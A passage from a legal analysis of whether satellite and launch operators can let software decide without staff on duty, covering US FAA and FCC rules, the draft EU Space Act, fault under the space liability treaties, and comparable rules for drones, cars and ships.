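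This is the clearest precedent in launch licensing for delegating a decision to software, but it covers only a narrow kind of software. The application must give the quantitative criteria for each abort rule, so the company must be able to state before the flight what the software will do. Software that follows fixed limits can meet that condition, but an AI agent that judged for itself whether a straying rocket might recover would probably fail it, because the system has no discretion once valid data show a broken limit.

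The decision to end a flight is also simpler than most of Tarnside's decisions. Once a rocket has broken a limit, ending the flight is nearly always the safer choice, and the company must design its limits to avoid aborts that would increase the risk to the public. Avoidance manoeuvres have no such default, because moving the satellite can be as dangerous as leaving it alone. Tarnside can still copy the method by agreeing the limits with the regulator and settling in advance what the software does when its data fail.

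The FAA may change these rules. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent body, to reconsider Part 450. On 13 August 2026, the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial edition of the regulations, still contained both the mission director and the flight abort provisions. A revision would affect the role of software mainly if it changed the mission director's duties or what a flight safety system may include. Until the FAA revises the rules, a US launch company needs a human to approve the start of a flight but can let software end it.

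### The trained operator at the earth station

The FCC licenses US satellites and the earth stations that communicate with them, which are ground radio stations that send commands to satellites or receive data from them. The main FCC satellite rule that assumes a human decides is section 25.271(b), which FindLaw, a legal information website, reproduces as it stood on 2 January 2025. It requires the licensee of a transmitting earth station to ensure that "a trained operator" is at the station, or at a designated remote control point, whenever the station transmits. The next sentence of the rule, which says that nobody needs an operator's licence to run the equipment, uses the word "person", making clear that the operator is a human being.

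The rule doesn't require the trained operator to approve or even read what the station sends. If Tarnside had US earth stations, its software could choose a manoeuvre and send the command while a member of staff sat at the control point. But Tarnside wants to run the night shift without staff, and the rule would prevent that. Suppose each of its 200 satellites has six eight-minute contacts a day. That is 160 hours of contact every day, spread over several stations, so at least one station is nearly always transmitting. Somebody would have to be at the control point day and night, so letting the software decide would save Tarnside nothing on overnight staffing.

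Section 25.271(c) gives the best clue to what the person is there to do. A licensee may run an earth station by remote control only if the person at the control point can monitor the transmissions well enough to keep them within the licence. If the station causes harmful interference to another licensee, that person must suspend its operation immediately. The FCC evidently wanted someone who could switch the transmitter off. That is a different skill from judging whether a satellite should move, and the section doesn't specify what the operator's training must cover, so a radio technician who knew nothing about orbits might well qualify.

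The same section already relies on automatic shut-off for a different fault. Licensees may use remote earth stations in their networks only if the stations are designed to stop transmitting when they lose synchronisation with the satellite's signal. The FCC therefore relies on a device when a station loses its satellite, but requires a person when a station interferes with somebody else. The difference may be justified, because a station can detect that it has lost a signal but may not detect that it is disturbing a receiver hundreds of kilometres away, so the problem may go unnoticed until someone complains. This supports having a person who can receive complaints and act on them, but it is a weaker argument for requiring that person to be in a particular place.

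Two features of the rule give Tarnside some flexibility. First, the duty falls on the licensee of the earth station, which may not be the company that owns the satellite. If Tarnside bought its contacts from a company that runs earth stations for many customers, that company would have to provide the trained operator, and Tarnside could close its own control room at night without breaking this rule. Second, section 25.271 doesn't require the remote control point to be in a control centre, so a trained employee with the right equipment at home might be enough. Tarnside would have to designate the place, secure it, and make sure the employee could monitor every station from there. The employee would probably have to stay awake, because the rule requires an operator to be present.

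### How the amateur radio rules let the person leave

The FCC has already solved a similar problem for amateur radio. Its amateur rules, in the eCFR's *Amateur Radio Service*, have had their present arrangement since 1989 and define three ways to control a station. Under local control, a control operator adjusts the station directly. Under remote control, the operator adjusts it through a link from somewhere else. Under automatic control, "devices and procedures" keep the station within the rules without the operator at a control point. The satellite rules have close equivalents of local and remote control, but section 25.271(b) has no equivalent of automatic control.

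Every amateur station, even one under automatic control, must have a control operator when it transmits. That operator must be a person with an amateur licence or an equivalent foreign authorisation, and the station's licensee designates them as responsible for its transmissions. If an automatically controlled station breaks the rules, the FCC therefore knows whom to ask, even if that person wasn't at the controls at the time.

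These provisions separate being responsible for a station from being present at it, whereas section 25.271(b) combines the two. For Tarnside, they show that the FCC has allowed equipment to operate while the person accountable for it is absent. They also apply in space, since an amateur station more than 50 kilometres above the Earth's surface counts as a space station.

But the comparison has limits. The amateur service is for people with no financial interest in it, so Tarnside could not move its stations into that category. The amateur rules also permit automatic control only for certain kinds of station, such as repeaters, which receive a signal and retransmit it on another channel. And the FCC was mainly concerned about interference, which ends when the station stops transmitting. A wrong manoeuvre command can use up fuel or cause a collision, which switching off the transmitter cannot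 undo. The amateur rules are good evidence that a regulator can manage without requiring a person to be present, but much weaker evidence about who should make irreversible decisions.

### Whether the FCC's new rules change this

The FCC is replacing all of Part 25, including the trained-operator rule in section 25.271, with a new Part 100. It published its proposal in December 2025 as *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025) and adopted the final order on 22 July 2026. Shortly after the vote, National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) still described Part 25 as the current framework and the new rules as not yet in effect. Licensees therefore can't assume that adoption of the order ended the trained-operator rule.

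The available accounts of the order don't show whether Part 100 keeps the trained-operator rule. The FCC announcement gives bonds, licence terms and application procedures as examples of what it rewrote. The main points in Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, include 20-year licences and nationwide licensing of earth stations, but not the staffing of control points. These omissions are weak evidence, because a summary of an order of nearly 300 pages could easily leave out a one-sentence staffing rule. The proposal covered operational rules as well as licensing, according to the background section of the order, FCC (2026), so the trained-operator rule was open to change. Tarnside should check the provisions on control of earth stations in Part 100, and their effective date, before it changes its staffing.

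The new rules generally favour software. Mondaq describes a move from design rules, which require detailed explanations, to performance standards that applicants certify they meet. Satellite companies will also have to share their predicted paths with approved tracking services and file periodic safety reports. Software can share the paths continuously and compile most of the reports. If the FCC applied the same approach to earth stations, it could require licensees to stop harmful interference within a set time and let them choose the method.

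Certification could also make things harder for a company that uses software in a new way, because a form that asks whether the applicant complies leaves little room to explain that a computer does a task the rule gives to a person. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026), another law firm's account, predicts that straightforward applications will become much easier and challenging ones will remain challenging. If Part 100 keeps a staffing rule, Tarnside would probably have to ask for a waiver. Existing licensees generally have to comply with the new rules unless they explain in a waiver request why they can't, so Tarnside would at least have a way to raise the question.

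### What the EU Space Act would require

The European Union has no space licensing law yet. Thirteen member states have their own, and the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in 2025 to harmonise their rules on safety, cybersecurity and the environment. The Act would also cover companies outside the EU that provide space services or satellite data in it. Tarnside would probably need to comply if it sold images to customers in the EU, wherever it is based.

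The provisions below come from the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a compromise text dated 30 March. The Council's presidency, the member state chairing the negotiations, prepared it for a meeting in April. Every national delegation had reserved its position on it.

On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee adopted a position on the proposed EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the member states (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026). The same day, a dozen US officials, including some from the FAA and the FCC, met European diplomats in Brussels to oppose the Act over its effect on foreign companies (UNN, *US opposed the EU’s new space law*, 2026). In late November the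 Act was still a draft, and its wording could change.

#### Launches

Under Article 60(4), a company whose risk assessment shows the need must fit its rocket with an on-board neutralisation system, which ends the flight if the rocket becomes dangerous. The system "shall be activated either remotely or automatically", so either a person on the ground or software may end the flight, as under the FAA's rules. The company must also submit the system's detailed requirements, its procedures and the results of its validation tests. It could comply with software alone if it could test the software and document what it does.

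#### Avoiding collisions

Several provisions of the draft assume or even require automation. For example, a constellation of 100 or more satellites must be designed and operated to allow automated processes in collision avoidance. Tarnside has 200 satellites, so it could not rely on an entirely manual procedure. However, the draft doesn't specify which steps must be automatic, and it would probably permit software that calculates a manoeuvre for a person to approve.

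The draft also sets different deadlines for manual and automatic avoidance systems. A company with a manual system must send its predicted path, including planned manoeuvres, one day before it manoeuvres. A company with an automatic system must send it "as soon as possible". This allows for satellites that settle their plans only hours in advance, but it could leave a neighbour with very little notice, the problem NASA and SpaceX had to solve before their automated fleets could share an orbit. A minimum notice period, or a ban on changing a plan after a certain time, would protect the neighbour better.

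Article 64 requires companies to subscribe to the EU's collision avoidance service and to report certain changes without delay. When the service issues a high interest event alert, which warns of a serious conjunction, the company must report whatever it did to avoid the collision. All these duties fall on the company, and software could perform them by sending messages.

Article 65a covers an alert about two satellites that can both manoeuvre. If both companies have registered with the EU service, they "shall seek to agree" on what to do within a reasonable period. If they can't agree, the service recommends a course of action. Companies can agree through software if they have authorised it, although the wording suggests two people negotiating. Two fleets that used a shared board to claim or refuse responsibility for each conjunction, as in NASA's Starling test, would arguably meet the requirement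 if the companies had accepted beforehand that an entry on the board binds them.

The draft doesn't define "a reasonable period" in Article 65a, and a period that is reasonable for a conjunction three days away would be too long for one three hours away. It also leaves it unclear who decides whether to follow the service's recommendation if no one at the company is awake. Software could follow it automatically if it arrived in a machine-readable form. Software can already check one of the article's conditions, that the manoeuvre must reduce the collision risk to a tenth of the alert threshold or less. Another condition requires the company to take "the utmost account" of crewed spacecraft, which calls for judgement unless the European standards bodies turn it into a measurable distance or probability. The draft includes a request for them to write a standard on the subject.

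#### People whom others can contact

Some provisions do require people. Under Article 67, a satellite company must supply the contact details of the staff in charge of collision avoidance and re-entry. For a satellite in low orbit that can manoeuvre, the company must also have a contact point that can respond within eight hours, day and night, or within 24 hours for higher orbits. The company that supplies the collision warnings must have "one person" available to give support within an hour.

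An eight-hour deadline lets Tarnside leave its control room empty overnight, because an on-call officer could read another company's 22:00 message at 06:00 and still be in time. But an automated manoeuvre may happen within five hours of the final plan, so the officer could meet the deadline and still reply after the satellites had passed each other. This contact is therefore a weak safeguard against collisions when two fleets manoeuvre at short notice. It is more useful for sorting out a disagreement afterwards, or for warning Tarnside that its software has been behaving strangely all week.

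#### Refuelling and repair in orbit

The rules for in-space services, such as refuelling, repairing or removing a satellite, have companies agree to the risk in advance, when they have time to consider it, but let software withdraw when a person would be too slow. The companies that own the two spacecraft must expressly consent before the operation starts and settle which control centre has decision-making authority at each stage. During the approach, the servicing spacecraft must be able to judge the risk of a collision in real time and trigger an avoidance manoeuvre by itself. If the conditions for continuing aren't met, either the spacecraft or the ground may cancel the operation. These requirements would apply from 2034.

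#### Knowledge and intent

Some rules outside the draft's sections on flying also depend on a state of mind. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of "becoming aware" of a significant cybersecurity incident. If Tarnside's software detects an intrusion at 01:00 on Saturday and staff read the alert on Monday, the draft doesn't settle which day the 24 hours began. Tarnside would be safer to assume Saturday and have the software wake somebody, because a regulator is unlikely to sympathise with a company that left an alert unread.

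When the Commission penalises a company it supervises, it has to consider whether "objective factors" show that "a person" acted intentionally or negligently. A fine can reach twice the profit gained or loss avoided, or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if those sums can't be calculated. For an automated breach, the Commission would presumably look for negligence in how the company chose, tested or supervised the software. Its officials could also demand explanations from staff, which assumes that someone there can explain what happened. Tarnside would need records detailed enough for a person who wasn't there to reconstruct the decision.

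Under one of the Parliament committee's proposed changes, certain applications could be deemed approved if the regulator missed its deadline, subject to exceptions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). That would shorten delays for companies, but an operator could also receive permission for an unfamiliar autonomous system that no official had assessed.

### National rules in Britain and France

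The Council's draft of the EU Act would let the member state that certifies a company impose stricter standards where they are objectively necessary and keep regulating matters the Act doesn't cover, such as insurance. A French satellite company would therefore still have to check the technical regulation that France issues under its 2008 space law. British companies work under British law, including the Space Industry Regulations 2021, which prescribe certain roles for licence holders.

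A prescribed role may be harder to adapt than the FAA's "position" if the regulator has to approve the individual who holds it. For each role, a company should check whether the rule requires a named individual, whether that individual has to be on site, and whether they have to make the decisions or only answer for them. A rule that requires only a named individual who answers for the work leaves the most decisions open to software.

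### Could an operator comply with nobody on duty?

The table applies the same test to the main provisions. It assumes an operator that has managers and daytime staff but whose software decides and acts while no one is on duty. The EU rows describe the March 2026 draft, which is not yet binding.

| Provision | What it assumes | Could the operator comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 417.103, older US launch rule | An employee gives final approval to launch | No |
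| 14 CFR 450.103, current US launch rule | Someone holds a position with authority to give final approval | Only with a human mission director, who might be able to approve in advance |
| 14 CFR 450.108, US flight abort | A system ends the flight when it breaks a set limit | Yes, if the limits are fixed beforehand |
| 47 CFR 25.271(b), US earth stations | A trained person is present during every transmission | No, unless another company holds the earth station licence and provides the person |
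| 47 CFR 25.271(c)(3), US remote control | The person at the control point suspends a station that causes interference | No |
| 47 CFR 97.3 and 97.7, US amateur radio | A licensed person is responsible but may be absent | Yes, for permitted types of station and without commercial use |
| EU draft, Article 60(4) | A person or a device neutralises the rocket | Yes |
| EU draft, Article 64 | The company reports without delay | Yes, by automatic message |
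| EU draft, Article 65a | Two companies try to agree within a reasonable period | Probably, if both have authorised their software to agree |
| EU draft, Article 67 and Annex IV | The company has staff whom others can contact, and answers within eight hours in low orbit | Yes, with someone on call |
| EU draft, Annex VI | A constellation of 100 or more satellites can automate parts of collision avoidance | Yes, though an entirely manual operator could not |

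## Establishing fault under the space treaties when software decided

A licence governs Tarnside's relations with its regulator. If a Tarnside satellite hits another country's satellite, the claim for compensation is between governments, under treaties from the 1960s and early 1970s. For a collision in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault, which the treaties do not define.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires of states

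Three articles of the Outer Space Treaty matter here, all in the United Nations' collected texts (2002). Under Article VI, a company's activities in space need its state's "authorization and continuing supervision". The duty is to supervise activities, so a state doesn't have to watch each manoeuvre, and the article doesn't require a company to leave decisions to a person. But a state that licensed Tarnside's software without asking how Tarnside had tested it, and never checked on it afterwards, would struggle to show that it had supervised Tarnside's activities.

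Article VII places liability on the launching state, which may not be the state that supervises the satellite, because a satellite run from one country often flies on another's rocket. Under a broad reading of Article VI, several states may be responsible for the same private activity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*.

Besides the duty to consult, Article IX requires states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of others. Ormsbee objects that consultation assumes decisions at human speed. This objection is strongest if the "activity" that requires consultation is a single manoeuvre. If the activity is running an automated fleet, the state has plenty of time to consult, because it learns of Tarnside's plan when Tarnside asks to change its licence. Another state may also request consultation, although the article sets no deadline for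 a reply. Ignoring such a request would make it harder for Tarnside's state to argue later that it had been careful.

### Two rules on liability

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, applies different rules depending on where the damage happens. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant has to show only that the object caused the damage. If Tarnside's software steered a failing satellite on to a warehouse, Tarnside's state would owe the same as if a controller had done it. It could reduce the sum only by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage.

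Article III covers damage to another state's spacecraft anywhere other than on the Earth's surface. A launching state pays for such damage only if it results from "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". Software isn't a person, so a claimant can't rely on the software's own fault. The claimant can rely on the state's own fault, for example in licensing, and probably on Tarnside's, because the Convention elsewhere refers to persons "natural or juridical", and juridical persons include companies.

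Only a state can bring a claim under the Convention, and it must do so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a year of negotiation fails, either state can require a three-member Claims Commission, whose award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. A company that has lost a satellite may sue in the launching state's courts instead, but its government can't then claim for the same loss under the Convention.

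Fault-based liability between states for a collision in space is almost untested. Li (2025), in the law review article *Autonomizing Outer Space*, counts one formal claim under the Liability Convention up to November 2024. Canada brought it after Cosmos 954, a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars, of which Canada claimed six million and received three million. Canada did not have to prove fault because the debris had landed on the ground. When a working American satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, destroyed each other in 2009, neither government made a claim under the Convention. Lawyers therefore argue about fault in orbit from the wording of Article III and from analogies, with no award to check their arguments against.

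### The argument that nobody is at fault

Li argues that the drafters pictured spacecraft under direct human control, so that an investigator could trace a collision to somebody's error or poor oversight. If an AI system chose the manoeuvre, there may be no such error to find. The claimant would then have to work out how the system reached its decision, which may be very difficult if the system learned its behaviour from data. If one system analysed the tracking data and another acted on the result, the claimant would also have to find out which one went wrong. Even then, the Convention provides no standard of care for judging whether the decision was faulty. The defending state could argue that it breached no standard because the system acted autonomously.

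The lack of a standard for fault is a problem, but it predates AI. Li reports that the drafters deliberately left the standard out because defining it would have delayed the treaty, and a claimant against a human controller would face the same problem.

The difficulty of interpreting AI systems probably matters less than Li suggests. A claimant can show that a manoeuvre was bad by comparing it with the data available at the time, without knowing why the software chose it. Courts judge people in much the same way. Some of the software that moves satellites, including Starlink's as NASA's engineers described it, also follows a rule its operator can state.

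Article III of the Liability Convention refers to the fault of a state or of persons. Software that chooses a manoeuvre raises a new problem, because no person is deciding anything at that moment.

### The reply that the fault came earlier

Article III does not require the fault to occur at the moment of the manoeuvre. Tarnside might have designed the software to act on stale data, or tested it against debris but never against a satellite that could also manoeuvre. It might have set the operating limits too loosely to stop anything, or ignored a month of odd manoeuvres. Each would be a fault by a company for which the state is responsible, and a regulator that saw the test results and approved them anyway might be at fault too.

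Li relies on the same idea in his proposal for reform. He proposes that an inquiry should ask whether the system's design, programming or operation departed from accepted standards, including in how it handled conditions nobody had anticipated. He therefore disagrees with the reply mostly about whether states have to write those standards first.

The reply leaves a gap. Suppose a well-trained controller enters a command with the wrong sign and sends a satellite down instead of up. Her mistake is the fault of a person for whom the state is responsible, so the state pays, however careful her employer was. Now suppose software makes an equally bad choice despite careful design, testing and supervision. On a strict reading, no person was at fault, so the state pays nothing. A state could then reduce its liability by letting its companies replace staff with software.

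A Claims Commission could close most of this gap by asking what a competent operator would have done with the same data, whether a person or software made the choice. The Convention does not define fault, so nothing in it rules this test out. The test resembles the "reasonable robot" standard that Kolt describes. Under it, a state would still not be at fault if its software acted sensibly on tracking data that turned out to be wrong. Some states would object that the test makes them pay for accidents no one could have prevented, and no precedent settles the point.

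### A collision between software and staff

Suppose Tarnside's satellite is due to pass dangerously close to a weather satellite at 06:00 on Friday. The weather satellite belongs to Pellworth, an invented company in another country, whose staff steer it manually.

At 22:00 on Thursday, Pellworth's controller decides to climb by 300 metres and posts the new path on a shared tracking service. At 01:45, Tarnside's software also decides to climb by 300 metres, using a copy of Pellworth's path that it downloaded at 20:00. It posts its plan at once and sends the command at 02:00. Pellworth's controller could still cancel during her last contact with her satellite at 02:30, but she hasn't looked at the service since 22:00. Both satellites climb at 03:00, and at 06:00 they collide and are lost.

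The software and the controller each made the mistake of acting on an old version of the other's plan. Each government claims against the other.

| What the claimant must prove | Pellworth's state, whose opponent used software | Tarnside's state, whose opponent used staff |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Tarnside's satellite destroyed Pellworth's | Pellworth's satellite destroyed Tarnside's |
| Fault of a person | Tarnside deployed software that didn't fetch the latest paths before acting | The controller didn't check the service before her last contact |
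| The fault caused the damage | With the 22:00 path, the software would have chosen differently | If she had looked, she would have cancelled the climb |
| Main evidence | Software version, settings, test records and logs | Shift records, the service's access log and her own account |
| Likely defence | Pellworth had 45 minutes to see the plan and cancel | Pellworth posted first, so Tarnside should have kept clear |

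Pellworth's state may have the easier case, even though no one at Tarnside decided anything that night. A software flaw remains until somebody fixes it, so a commission could run the same version with the same inputs and watch it repeat the mistake. The commission could not recreate the controller's attention at 02:30. But Tarnside holds the software and the records, and no article of the Convention compels it to hand them over.

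The case becomes much harder for Pellworth's state if the software did fetch the 22:00 path but climbed anyway because of something it had learned in training. The state would then have to show that Tarnside's testing was inadequate, or that a careful company would have added a limit blocking any manoeuvre that raises the collision risk on the latest data. The second argument is good because such a limit is simple to state. If Tarnside had the limit and the tracking data were wrong, the claim would probably fail, as it would against a careful controller who had relied on the same data.

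Suppose the commission finds both sides equally at fault. If the weather satellite was worth 40 million dollars and Tarnside's two million, halving each claim would leave Tarnside's state owing 20 million and receiving one million. The Convention requires compensation to follow "the principles of justice and equity", but it does not provide for this halving. Its only rule on sharing liability covers damage to a third state. If debris from the two satellites destroyed a third country's satellite, that country would have to prove fault by either state and could then recover the full amount from one of them. The two states would split the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody could establish how much each was to blame.

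This example assumes that neither country had any part in launching the other's satellite. Li points out that when several states take part in a launch, the liable state may be the injured company's own state. The Convention doesn't cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals, so the company could have no claim under it.

### Proposals for reform

Li proposes three changes to the Convention. First, he would widen the term "launching state" to include states that procure or control the AI system, and eventually private companies. This would give Pellworth's state more parties to claim against, but the state would still have to prove fault.

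Second, Li would make a launching state absolutely liable for ground damage from an AI-controlled object only if the AI system lacked proper certification. Otherwise the claimant would have to prove fault. He argues that states have less control over autonomous systems, and that information about spacecraft is easier to find than it was in 1972. This is the weakest of his proposals, because absolute liability already works without a human decision-maker and a state still chooses whether to license the software. The details a claimant would need are also often commercial secrets. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, whom Li quotes, see no particular difficulty in applying absolute liability to autonomous objects. Li would keep the present rule until states have agreed on certification standards.

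His third proposal, standards of care that become stricter as human control decreases, is more useful. It may not need an amendment, since a commission could use agreed standards to interpret "fault". Amendments to the Convention are slow and bind only the states that accept them. By Li's count, 100 states had ratified the Convention by late 2024, so an amendment would need more than 50 acceptances to take effect, and the countries with the largest fleets could still stay out.

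A working group of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), a professional body, relies more on non-binding instruments. Its report, *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), covers a United Nations resolution on AI in space, technical standards, and AI guidelines within a proposed code of conduct for space activities. The foreword presents the report as the study group's contribution to the debate, not the Institute's formal position. States could agree on non-binding texts sooner than on a treaty, and a commission might treat a departure from them as evidence of fault, though a state that had opposed the resolution would presumably dispute that.

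The working group also looks to aviation and maritime treaties for models of liability. The Montreal Convention on air travel, for example, presumes the airline's fault. When a passenger dies or is injured, the airline is liable for damages above a fixed sum unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Under a similar rule for orbit, Tarnside's state would have to produce the test records or lose the case.

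Presuming fault only against automated operators would be unfair when the human-run satellite caused the collision. Maritime lawyers have raised the same objection to strict liability for autonomous ships, according to CMI (2025), a report from their international association. If the presumption applied to everyone, Tarnside and Pellworth would both have to prove that they were careful, and in the example neither could. A narrower rule might work better, where fault is presumed only if an operator can't produce a record of how it made the decision. Software can log every input, so automated operators could comply cheaply.

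A commission could make fault somewhat easier to prove without any new rule. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice declined to presume Albania's fault from its control of its own waters, but it let the United Kingdom rely on inferences because the United Kingdom could not get direct proof. Pellworth's state could ask to do the same if Tarnside withheld its logs.

The remaining proposal is a right of way for satellites. Guoyu Wang of the Beijing Institute of Technology told a symposium in Vienna in April 2026 that no treaty settles which of two satellites on a collision course has to move. In the talk, summarised in IISL's *Legal Approaches for a Safe Space Environment* (2026), he proposed six right-of-way principles that would also provide standards for defining fault. One places the burden on whoever created the risk, and others favour public-interest missions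 or the cheaper manoeuvre.

These principles can conflict. Pellworth could claim priority because its weather satellite serves the public, while Tarnside could reply that Pellworth had more fuel to spare. Neither the software nor the controller could have settled that at two in the morning. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. It could be, for example, that the first operator to post a manoeuvre may carry it out and the other must hold its course. Under that rule Tarnside was in the wrong, and no one needs to ask what any person knew or intended. That makes it the most promising reform for collisions between working satellites. The EU's draft procedure for companies that can't agree on who should move could serve a similar purpose among those registered with its service. A right of way would not help with debris, which can't manoeuvre, or where two governments calculate different risks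 for the same approach, as China and the United States did over Tiangong.

### Discussion at the United Nations

States would probably negotiate such a rule in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which met from 5 to 16 May 2025 (United Nations, *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session*, 2025). Orbital debris has been one of its main subjects. *Legal Issues in Outer Space*, a brief by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states, covers the subcommittee's recent discussions of legal mechanisms for limiting and removing debris.

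The 2026 session was shorter, running from 15 to 22 April, and a UN cash shortage disrupted its arrangements. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), the UN space office's page on the session, lists informal consultations on the legal and policy aspects of space traffic management but none devoted to AI. Luxembourg supported Germany's proposal that government experts discuss space traffic management, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Luxembourg mentioned AI only as a feature of commercial projects it supports.

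The subcommittee's working group on the five space treaties has been working on information sharing and expects to complete its final report at the next session, according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026). Better information would help claimants like Pellworth's state, but it wouldn't define fault. In the full committee, a separate group on the long-term sustainability of space activities could not agree on all of its work plan and will try again by February 2027, the Secure World Foundation reports. A binding right of way is therefore unlikely soon. Until there is one, a Claims Commission would probably look to national licences for evidence of what a careful operator does, so the limits and records that Tarnside's regulator requires could decide a claim against Tarnside's state.

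## How rules for drones, cars and ships replaced the pilot, driver and captain

Aviation, road and shipping law each made one person answer for a machine because that person was at the controls. As software took over the controls, lawmakers adapted in three ways. American drone regulators and the British Parliament moved the duty from an individual to a company. Germany kept a named human supervisor, who may look after many driverless cars. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, kept the ship's master but let the master work ashore.

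### Drones: from the pilot to the company

Most commercial flights by small drones in the United States come under Part 107 of the FAA's rules. A certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight and has the final say over it. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, someone in the crew has to keep the drone in sight, and one person may not fly two drones at once.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), such as parcel deliveries and surveys. Part 108 has no remote pilot role. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two other positions, neither of which would require a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary.

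Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rules, software would fly the drone and the company would be responsible for the flight. A data service approved by the FAA could help keep the drone clear of other aircraft. The FAA reasoned that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because a drone carries no "responsible person" who could take control, according to a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the proposal as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable.

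The company would still have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, and supervisors and coordinators could face fingerprint-based criminal record checks. But according to *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, companies must designate a supervisor, and flight coordinators only "as needed". A company with a night shift could argue that a sufficiently automated flight needs no coordinator. The FAA could test that argument, because it would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

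DroneUp, a drone company, opposes abolishing the remote pilot because the coordinator job that would replace it lacks the rigour of pilot certification. In public comments summarised by DLA Piper (2025), other companies object that coordinators could give only high-level commands through an automated system, so nobody could fly the drone by hand. The second objection is more serious, because nobody could help if the automation failed. It also weakens the first, since a coordinator who can only tell a drone to land or turn back has little use for flying skills. Satellite staff are used to working without manual control. Tarnside's flight controllers send commands and have never steered a satellite by hand.

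The rule was not final on 3 December 2026. It had been under White House review since 10 July, and the statutory deadline was 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. An executive order had called for the final rule by 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and a second round of public comments. The second round did not cover the staffing rules, and the Transportation Department's chief of staff said the final rule would be very close to the published proposal, so the two new positions will probably remain in the final rule. No company has worked under them yet.

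More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed a different question, which aircraft must give way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Under the proposal, a drone would yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position but would have priority over most that don't, with exceptions near airports and over the densest areas. Many commenters disliked making crewed aircraft yield to drones, and some thought drones should bear more of the cost. A similar rule in orbit would reward operators who publish their satellites' paths, which many still don't. Satellite operators would have less reason to object, since publishing a path needs no new equipment on board.

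### Cars: the British and German answers

Careless driving is an offence in Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, based on recommendations by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, exempts the driver from that offence while the car is driving itself. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

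Some of these vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set period, whether or not the user has responded. On a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

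The Act's most useful drafting device is the "traffic infraction", which an authorised car commits when it does something that would be an offence with a person in control. The regulator can then act against the company without asking what anyone knew or intended. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, whereas the Liability Convention sets no such benchmark for satellites.

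The government said in June 2025 that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027, and that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services would run under separate permits from spring 2026. On that timetable, no self-driving entity could have faced a penalty under the full scheme by late 2026.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Every such vehicle needs a technical supervisor, whom the Act defines as a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres for it. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the software may not break the traffic rule on its own. It stops the car safely, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car continues only if the supervisor approves. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone,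 the car must not carry it out.

Ordinary driving is therefore a delegated decision in Germany, while breaking a traffic rule to get past an obstacle is an approval decision. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, and the Act doesn't limit how many cars each supervisor may oversee. Responsibility for damage stays mainly with the vehicle's keeper and its insurer. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering or technical qualification, which the FAA's proposal doesn't require of its coordinators.

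Experience with the German law is limited. In 2022 the authorities approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a car park at Stuttgart airport, where cars move slowly and can stop at any time. Up to 2025 most passenger services on public roads were still trials with a safety driver on board, so they provide little evidence about how many cars one supervisor can handle.

California has had driverless taxis for longer, but its rule on traffic tickets still referred to the driver. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers send a notice of non-compliance to the manufacturer instead.

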